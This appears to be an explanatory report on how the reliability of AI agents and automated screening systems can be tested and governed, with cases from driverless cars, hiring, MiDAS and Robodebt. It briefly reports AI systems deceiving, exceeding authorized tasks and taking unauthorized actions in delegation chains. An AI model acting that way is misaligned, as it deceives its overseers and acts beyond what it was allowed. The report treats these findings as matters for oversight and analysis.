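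Automation can make extreme losses more likely, because one piece of software can make the same mistake about every applicant, whereas a hundred recruiters would make different mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave safety out of their overall reliability score for agents and treat it as a hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a good average. Sheridan and Parasuraman use expected value in their own rule for choosing between people and machines, but they also discuss other criteria. For a company that one loss could bankrupt, limiting the worst outcome is a sensible alternative to maximizing expected value.

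Irreversible errors need separate treatment because they can't be corrected later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent must ask a person if its confidence is too low, or if the action would exceed a spending limit or is irreversible. Even an agent that is 99.9% sure therefore has to ask before deleting a file. This protects against misplaced confidence, which a confidence threshold can't do.

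The guide counts sending an email as irreversible, though, so a recruiter following it would have to approve all 740 rejections, and might well press "approve all". Making the decisions easier to reverse would probably do more good. The employer could hold each rejection for three days and send at most 50 a day. If a bad update marked everyone for rejection, a recruiter who noticed within three days could cancel the whole batch, and the daily cap would limit the damage if they noticed later. These safeguards would help even if nobody knew how likely such an update was, but some applicants would wait about three weeks for an answer.

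## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

An employer that sets a limit on its software's error rate also needs a way to check that the software meets it. Suppose the software may wrongly reject at most 1% of qualified applicants. The vendor tests it on 100 people known to be qualified, and it accepts them all. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because software that wrongly rejects 1% of qualified people would get the same perfect score 37% of the time.

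A longer test is harder to pass by luck. If the cases are independent and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the employer needs this chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The test therefore needs about 3/*p* cases, all error-free.

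| Claim | Error-free testing needed |
| --- | --- |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 cases |
| Error rate below 0.1% | About 3,000 cases |
| Less than one failure per billion hours | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

These are the smallest tests that could support each claim, and good software often fails them. Software with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gets through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. A test of the same 1% limit needs 473 cases if it allows one error and 628 if it allows two. The employer has to choose the test before starting. If it plans on 299 cases but extends the test to 473 whenever it finds one error, software that is wrong 1% of the time will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. An employer that stops at 299 cases with one error can claim only that the error rate is below about 1.6%.

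Showing that the 1% limit holds separately for each of eight groups of applicants takes 299 qualified people per group, or 2,392 in total. To be 95% confident in all eight claims at once, the employer would need 505 per group, or 4,040 in total. The smallest group is the hardest to test. If it makes up 2% of applicants and a fifth of its members are qualified, the employer would need about 75,000 applications to find 299 qualified members. If the employer tested just 30 and found no errors, it could claim only that the error rate for that group is below about 10%.

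Parasuraman and colleagues warned in their 2000 paper that a reliability figure such as .997 is an estimated mean, and that its variance may be large. If that figure comes from 3 errors in 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Even a precisely estimated mean can hide a lot of variation between months or types of job.

### Why can't testing prove extreme reliability?

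In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A single copy with that failure rate would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

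Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, removing a few bugs cut one program's chance of failure from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. They extended the trend for this program and five others until each reached the aircraft target. Finding the last bug would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testing tends to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each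 caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and in some large systems fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Another strategy is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others and tend to make every version fail. Testing can't rule out these shared failures at the highest levels of reliability. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester who ran them for 100 years would probably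 never see it.

These calculations are for software that runs continuously, like flight controls. Butler and Finelli note that testers could demonstrate the same reliability in 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. Screening software is closer to this case, since it could score a million made-up applications fairly quickly. But Butler and Finelli also note that somebody must determine whether each answer is right.

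In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt might now be whether the test equipment and the answer key could be trusted. The employer faces this doubt even in a small test. If 1% of its answer key is wrong, perfect software will appear to make about three errors in 299 cases.

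Littlewood and Strigini also thought that how much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They denied having set a universal limit, though other writers often attributed one to them.

### What can other kinds of evidence add?

A fault tree starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In the earlier hiring example, a fault that would reject every applicant occurred twice a year, and an automatic check had to stop 99 in 100 of these faults so that one reached applicants only once in 50 years. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 150 years without a mass rejection, but demonstrating that the check stops 99 in 100 faults takes only 299 simulated faults.

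Multiplying the two figures assumes that the fault and the check's failures are independent. If one such fault in ten also disables the check, perhaps because the system and the check rely on the same database, mass rejections will get through about once every five years. The tree also omits any failure that nobody thought of.

Bayesian methods let the employer take into account what it already believes. Suppose it treats its experience with a similar product as worth 200 error-free cases. About 100 new cases without an error would then support the 1% claim. The figure of 200 is hard to justify because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, as Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993.

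By their calculations, a good record is much weaker evidence of reliability than people might expect. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. If a company's development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, someone with no other information should still expect a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will fall short. A 1,000-hour test can support a median time to failure of a million hours only if the observer more or less believed that figure beforehand.

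With staged operation, the employer would let the software send a few rejections a week, check them, and increase the number as the record grows. This limits the harm while evidence is scarce, but it assumes that the early applications resemble the later ones and that somebody checks the results. Littlewood and Strigini thought that a looser reliability target could be an option early in a system's life, but that choosing it would be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence can't settle.

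A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers write a similar "reliability case" before giving an AI system more autonomy. It states the system's purpose and operating conditions, what counts as a failure, the test results, how people will monitor the system, and what would make the evidence out of date. For the employer, this would at least prevent a vendor from using tests on warehouse applications to support claims about hiring nurses. But a safety case is only as good as its evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that even people who relied on IEC 61508, the standard behind safety integrity levels, had not agreed on what following its recommended practices showed about a system's actual reliability.

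### How much have driverless cars proved?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars did better would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing nearly 100 deaths.

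Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost 275 million miles. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in five US cities. The results so far are very good:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
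| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | About 182 | About 1,023 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94% to 98% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human figures as exact. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because it is based on only about three events. Deaths are rarer still, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse them separately. The 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would be enough only if nobody had died. The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries is therefore much stronger than the evidence about deaths, although a large drop in serious crashes makes a drop in deaths likely.

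Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-recorded crashes in the areas where it operates, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the number of human injury crashes to account for the 32% that a federal estimate says are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Location affects the benchmark more than this correction does. In Waymo's data up to March 2026, the human benchmark was 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix, so comparing its cars with a national average would make little sense.

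The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of US car insurers, did its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the Waymo rate is based on only 64 driverless crashes, so, allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

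The institute found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Results for individual cities varied more. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict, but they show how much a headline percentage can depend on what researchers count.

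As Waymo correctly points out, the precision of a comparison depends mainly on the number of events in the smaller group, and about 182 injury crashes are enough to detect a difference as large as the one it reports. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) includes the criticism that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, which limits direct comparison, but this is a weak objection to the injury figures.

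A better criticism is that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Some critics think the results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are now. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should probably use that comparison too, but someone choosing between taking a robotaxi and driving a new car sober needs a different one. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that summary figures can be used as publicity to play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

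Raw crash counts can also overstate the danger. Infobae reports that Waymo's cars were in 797 crashes in six months, according to federal records, but those records include any physical contact. In about 41% of the collisions Waymo had reported by March, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

### What makes test results stop applying?

All of these calculations assume that future cases will resemble past ones. Waymo's five cities get no significant snow, so neither its crash data nor the human benchmark includes much winter driving. The company plans to open in Toronto in 2028. Its 271 million miles are of very little use for predicting how safely its cars will drive there in January, and more summer miles in Phoenix wouldn't help. Similarly, an employer that tested its hiring software only on local graduates knows little about how the software will treat applicants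 with foreign degrees.

Software updates raise a similar problem. Pan and colleagues warn that reliability evidence expires when the model, its data sources or its tools change. Littlewood and Strigini thought that only a long run without trouble could give confidence that a fix had introduced no new fault. Waymo's record covers several years of changing software, so its average may not describe the version now on the road. Reassuringly, the reduction in injury crashes was 79% in the first 56.7 million miles and has since stayed at about that level or better.

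Few employers will want to find 299 new qualified applicants after every update. They could test the software on the same 299 again, which would catch any update that breaks something obvious. But if the vendor sees the errors and adjusts the software until they disappear, a perfect score will no longer show that the error rate among other applicants is below 1%. The employer should keep some cases that the vendor never sees.

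Dependent cases make a test look larger than it is. If the employer makes 299 test résumés by rewording 30 originals about ten times each, and the software treats all versions of an original alike, the test contains only 30 independent cases. A perfect score would then support an error-rate limit of about 10%, not 1%. Running an AI agent repeatedly on one task has the same weakness, although it shows whether the agent is consistent.

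Real failures also tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 times that self-driving cars left autonomous mode during tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, and a standard analysis that treated the events as independent gave weak evidence of improvement. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected for independent events. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change, and concluded that monitoring should continue.

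Finally, testers can't count errors they don't notice. If they catch only one error in five, the employer needs about 1,500 cases with no visible errors, not 299, to support the 1% claim. Car crashes are fairly easy to count because they leave damage, and US regulators require companies like Waymo to report them. Even so, IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Employers have no comparable system for false rejections.

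## How reliable are current AI agents?

Most tests of AI agents report the share of tasks an agent completes, often from a single attempt at each. Suppose the employer has an agent that arranges interviews and succeeds on 90% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent gets five in a row right only 59% of the time (0.9^5) and ten in a row 35% of the time. To get five in a row right 90% of the time, it would have to succeed on about 98% of attempts.

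In 2024 Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure along with τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests. They called it pass^k. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, requires only one of the *k* attempts to succeed. Two agents with the same average can do very differently on both:

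| | 90% chance of success on every task | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 99.999% | 90% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 59% | 90% |

If repeated attempts are independent, an agent with a 90% average has a pass^5 of at least 59%, because differences between tasks can only raise it. The second agent is much easier to use safely, since the employer can find out which tasks it fails on and give those to a recruiter. The first is better if somebody will look at five drafts and keep the best one.

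Real agents fall in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If it had an even chance on each task in that last group, its average success rate would be 50% and its pass^5 about 34%. An agent with an even chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^5 of 3%.

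### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability, and found four recurring dimensions. They turned these into twelve metrics for AI agents:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
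| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats or tools change, and when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, such as issuing refunds and changing bookings, but they used only 26 because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

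Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each request five ways, injected faults, such as failed logins, with 20% probability, and changed details like date formats. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether they had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Every model had low outcome consistency, meaning that agents often failed tasks they could solve on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied a lot. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Surprisingly, many did worse when somebody reworded the request, though the latest models had improved a little.

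Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. The formula may also be part of the explanation. For each task, outcome consistency is

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but no successes at all also score 1. A weak model that always fails a hard task therefore gets full marks, while a better one that succeeds three times out of five gets almost nothing. Some of the slow progress on consistency could come from agents that are beginning to solve tasks they used to fail every time. Pass^k doesn't have this quirk, because an agent that always fails scores 0. Still, an airline whose agent grants the same refund three times out of five has a real problem, even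 if last year's agent never managed it.

Calibration generally improved, most clearly in the Claude models. On GAIA, however, some of the newest models had become worse at telling their successes from their failures. This is more worrying than poor calibration for an employer that wants an agent to refer doubtful cases to a recruiter. An agent that is too confident about everything can still refer the half of its cases it is least sure of, provided it ranks them correctly.

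The faulty τ-bench tasks made agents look less well calibrated than they were, because an agent that was confident in a correct answer looked overconfident when the answer key was wrong. When the researchers removed those tasks, agents' measured consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, so bad answer keys explain only part of the unreliability.

The newest models also broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare. The safety score multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, which ranges from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. A minor violation on one task in 10 has the same effect on the score as a severe one on one task in 40, so the separate counts by severity are more useful. Even these counts provide little information about rare events. If an agent committed no severe violations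 on the 26 airline tasks, the employer could be 95% confident only that it would commit one on fewer than about 11% of similar tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work and that the AI judge can be wrong. They also tested each agent with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different one might change the results. Where possible, they chose settings that minimized variation in the models' answers, so the same agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and developers have since released stronger ones.

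### Will better models solve the problem?

Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as the agents improve. Rabanser and colleagues therefore see little practical relevance in the argument that greater capability could eventually make agents reliable, though they accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent.

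The point about benchmarks is not very convincing, since a harder benchmark doesn't make arranging interviews harder. On a fixed job, rising accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency. An agent that averages 99% must have a pass^5 between 95% and 99%. But many agents will act far more than five times. An agent with an independent 0.1% chance of error on each of the employer's 740 rejection emails would get them all right only 48% of the time.

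Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work before it takes effect. If the agent acts alone, no one catches its failures first. They suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use. Their advice is close to what Parasuraman and colleagues concluded in 2000, but it relies more on the person checking, and experiments on complacency suggest that people are often less reliable checkers than this assumes.

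Having one agent check another doesn't necessarily help, because both can fail on the same cases, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail on the same cases. In some hierarchies of agents, longer chains of delegation also led to more unauthorized actions, even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

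### How long a task can an agent complete?

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a person needs, as a measure of difficulty, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

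The latest figures are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

An agent that fails half the time shouldn't work alone on anything important, and horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025 but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

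The fitted curve does give a rough idea of how steep the drop might be. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task, then

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls with length. The two published horizons for Opus 4.5 imply that β is about 0.58, which gives these results:

| Success rate | Task length | |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | Reported |
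| 80% | 27 minutes | Reported |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Extrapolated |

The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because METR's tasks provide very little evidence about that end of the curve. Newer models also do much better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, released in early 2026, at four hours. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, the same formula would give a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

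METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. If it is right, and the doubling every 3.6 months continues, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length two to three and a half years after reaching 50%. That supports the view that better models will eventually be reliable enough for many jobs, but it also means that agents reach a given 50% horizon years before they can safely do tasks of that length alone.

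The measurements are uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that modelling choices matter more as models come to solve most of the available tasks.

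### From tidy tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which much real work lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of about two hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. Success rates also differed greatly by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

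Some of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. A task that METR counts as 20 hours might take an insider two, which could explain most of the difference at 50% success. The gap looks larger at 80%. Naam estimates the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon is 15 to 27 times as long, though the comparison involves different models and months.

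Agents also do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which of two applicants would be the better nurse is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a bug, where a computer can check the answer.

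### Deciding what an agent may do alone

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes rules for deciding how much autonomy to give an AI at work. A team rates each type of task by how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error would do, and how good the AI's record is on that type of task. A matrix then assigns each type of task to one of four tiers. At tier 1 the AI assists a person, at tier 2 a person reviews everything it produces, at tier 3 a person checks a sample, and at tier 4 the AI works independently within set limits, with occasional audits.

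The AI can improve its record only through work at lower tiers, so a model with excellent benchmark scores still starts as "unproven" on a new type of task. Bara recommends at least three work cycles before moving from tier 1 to tier 2, five more before tier 3 and eight more before tier 4. A critical error triggers a move to a lower tier immediately, and any team member can start one without formal approval.

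Tasks where an error could do serious harm never go above tier 2, however good the record. If the result is also hard to verify, the matrix excludes AI altogether. That would probably apply to the employer's rejections, since nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

A team could promote an agent on little evidence, though. Suppose an agent does ten tasks per cycle at tier 3 and a person checks 20% of them, the starting rate that Bara suggests. After eight cycles, the team has checked 16 tasks. Even if all 16 were correct, the team could be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 17%. Automated checks would add some evidence, and a team could raise the sampling rate before a promotion. Bara calls the thresholds reasoned estimates and leaves field tests to future work.

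Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, instead classify agents by what they could do. Their framework scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether its actions are reversible and how many people they could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset one serious danger. Full autonomy, the top level on Feng and colleagues' scale, also puts an agent in this tier, which calls for controls such as validation by an outside party. But none of the twelve dimensions measures how often the agent is wrong. An agent with a long, clean record would get the same tier as an untested one with the same powers, so an employer would also need something like Bara's record of past work.

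Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*.

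Good scores for consistency and calibration wouldn't have ruled out problems like these. Rabanser and colleagues did not test whether agents share their users' goals, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended.

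## What happened where screening decisions were fully automated?

Governments and clinics let software decide cases on its own long before today's AI agents, and some of the results are well documented. A Michigan state agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had committed unemployment fraud. The Australian government, under a scheme nicknamed Robodebt, demanded money from people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. American clinics use an AI system to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the images.

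| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Eye screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the software did | Flagged claimants, found fraud, sent notices and started collection | Estimated people's income and compared it with what they had reported | Makes the diagnosis, but leaves treatment to a specialist |
| Evidence beforehand | The known error rates all date from after launch | A pilot, with doubts about legality set aside | A trial of 900 patients, with thresholds set in advance |
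| Who bore the errors | Claimants, who lost wages and tax refunds | Recipients, who repaid money they didn't owe | Patients, through missed disease or a needless specialist visit |
| How errors came to light | Appeals, lawsuits and audits | Tribunal rulings, a lawsuit and a public inquiry | Specialists examine the patients it flags, and the rest are due a retest in 12 months |

These three cases are too few to establish how often full automation goes wrong, and they are a biased sample. The first two are famous because they failed, and the third is well documented because a regulator demanded evidence. Agencies have little reason to publish studies of software that works tolerably, and they can't report failures they haven't noticed. The cases are more useful for understanding how such systems fail and what a more careful approach looks like.

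### Fraud findings in Michigan

MiDAS went live in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from one of several lawsuits over the system, describes how it worked:

- It compared employers' pay records with benefit records, and flagged anyone with earnings in a quarter when they also drew benefits.
- It sent the person a questionnaire.
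- It used the answers, or the lack of any, to decide whether the person had committed fraud.
- It sent notices of the decision and the penalty.
- If the person neither appealed nor paid, it intercepted their tax refunds. If that wasn't enough, the agency took part of their wages.

The questionnaire included questions on whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. Three of them, including "I needed the money", led to a finding of fraud, even if the person had just denied lying. Failing to reply within 10 days, or 14 by post, also led to an automatic finding of fraud. Michigan law requires intent for fraud, but MiDAS had no way of determining intent.

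Many people found out too late to appeal. The system reviewed claims from the previous six years, so notices went to people whose benefits had ended long before. Those who had chosen paperless notices got an email telling them to check their account, but it did not mention fraud. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, plus interest. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, was billed $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty after she didn't answer the questionnaire. She said she hadn't known about it, although someone had checked her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the decision.

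Staff had been reluctant to find fraud because they saw the finding as too punitive, a reluctance that in hindsight looks like a safeguard. A contractor had recommended automation partly to change that culture.

The best-known error rate for MiDAS is 93%. It comes from an early state review of some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The final figures, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

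| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, that is about 44,000 reversed fraud findings, or 70% of the cases. A person whose finding was reversed may still not have been entitled to the money. According to the agency, most of these people had received benefits they shouldn't have, but without intending fraud. The reviewers also overturned every finding based only on a missing reply, whatever the person had done.

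It isn't clear how many of the decisions were fully automatic. The final review attributes 64% of its cases to the computer, but the court records an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of all the findings potentially came from "auto-adjudication". The parties in the lawsuit didn't use that term consistently. One label for the whole process was bound to cause confusion, because a person could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire. In Cahoo's case, an employee had opened the investigation by hand.

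The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later began refunding more than $20.8 million. A class action over the seizure of people's money without due process ended in a $20 million settlement, which has received final approval (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Only about 3,000 people share it (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), partly because the state's Supreme Court had excluded anyone whose money the agency first took before March 9, 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022).

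While the system ran, its mistakes cost the agency very little. Penalties and interest went into a state fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Not all of that money came from wrongful findings, but nobody would have suspected a problem from the fund's balance.

### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from 2015 to November 2019. It spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with the income the person had reported when claiming benefits.

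Suppose a student earns $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stops work, claims benefits for the second half, and correctly reports earning nothing while on them. Averaging spreads the $26,000 across the year's 26 fortnights, so the student seems to have hidden $1,000 of income every fortnight while on benefits. Students were especially likely to have this problem because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry.

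The person then had to explain the difference. If they didn't provide enough information, the government treated the averaged figure as correct and the difference as a debt. This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which whoever claims a debt must prove it. The scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11, so some people would have needed payslips that were at least four years old.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The government took some of the money from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts.

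The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the scheme was inaccurate and unlawful. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The inquiry also changed the legal case. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a A$112 million settlement, on top of refunds. The judge then saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. After the inquiry produced new evidence, the applicants added a claim that officials had abused their office, and in June 2026 the court replaced the settlement with one that adds A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people will share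 that money, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Some of it is for people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme. The judge noted many documented deaths connected to these debts.

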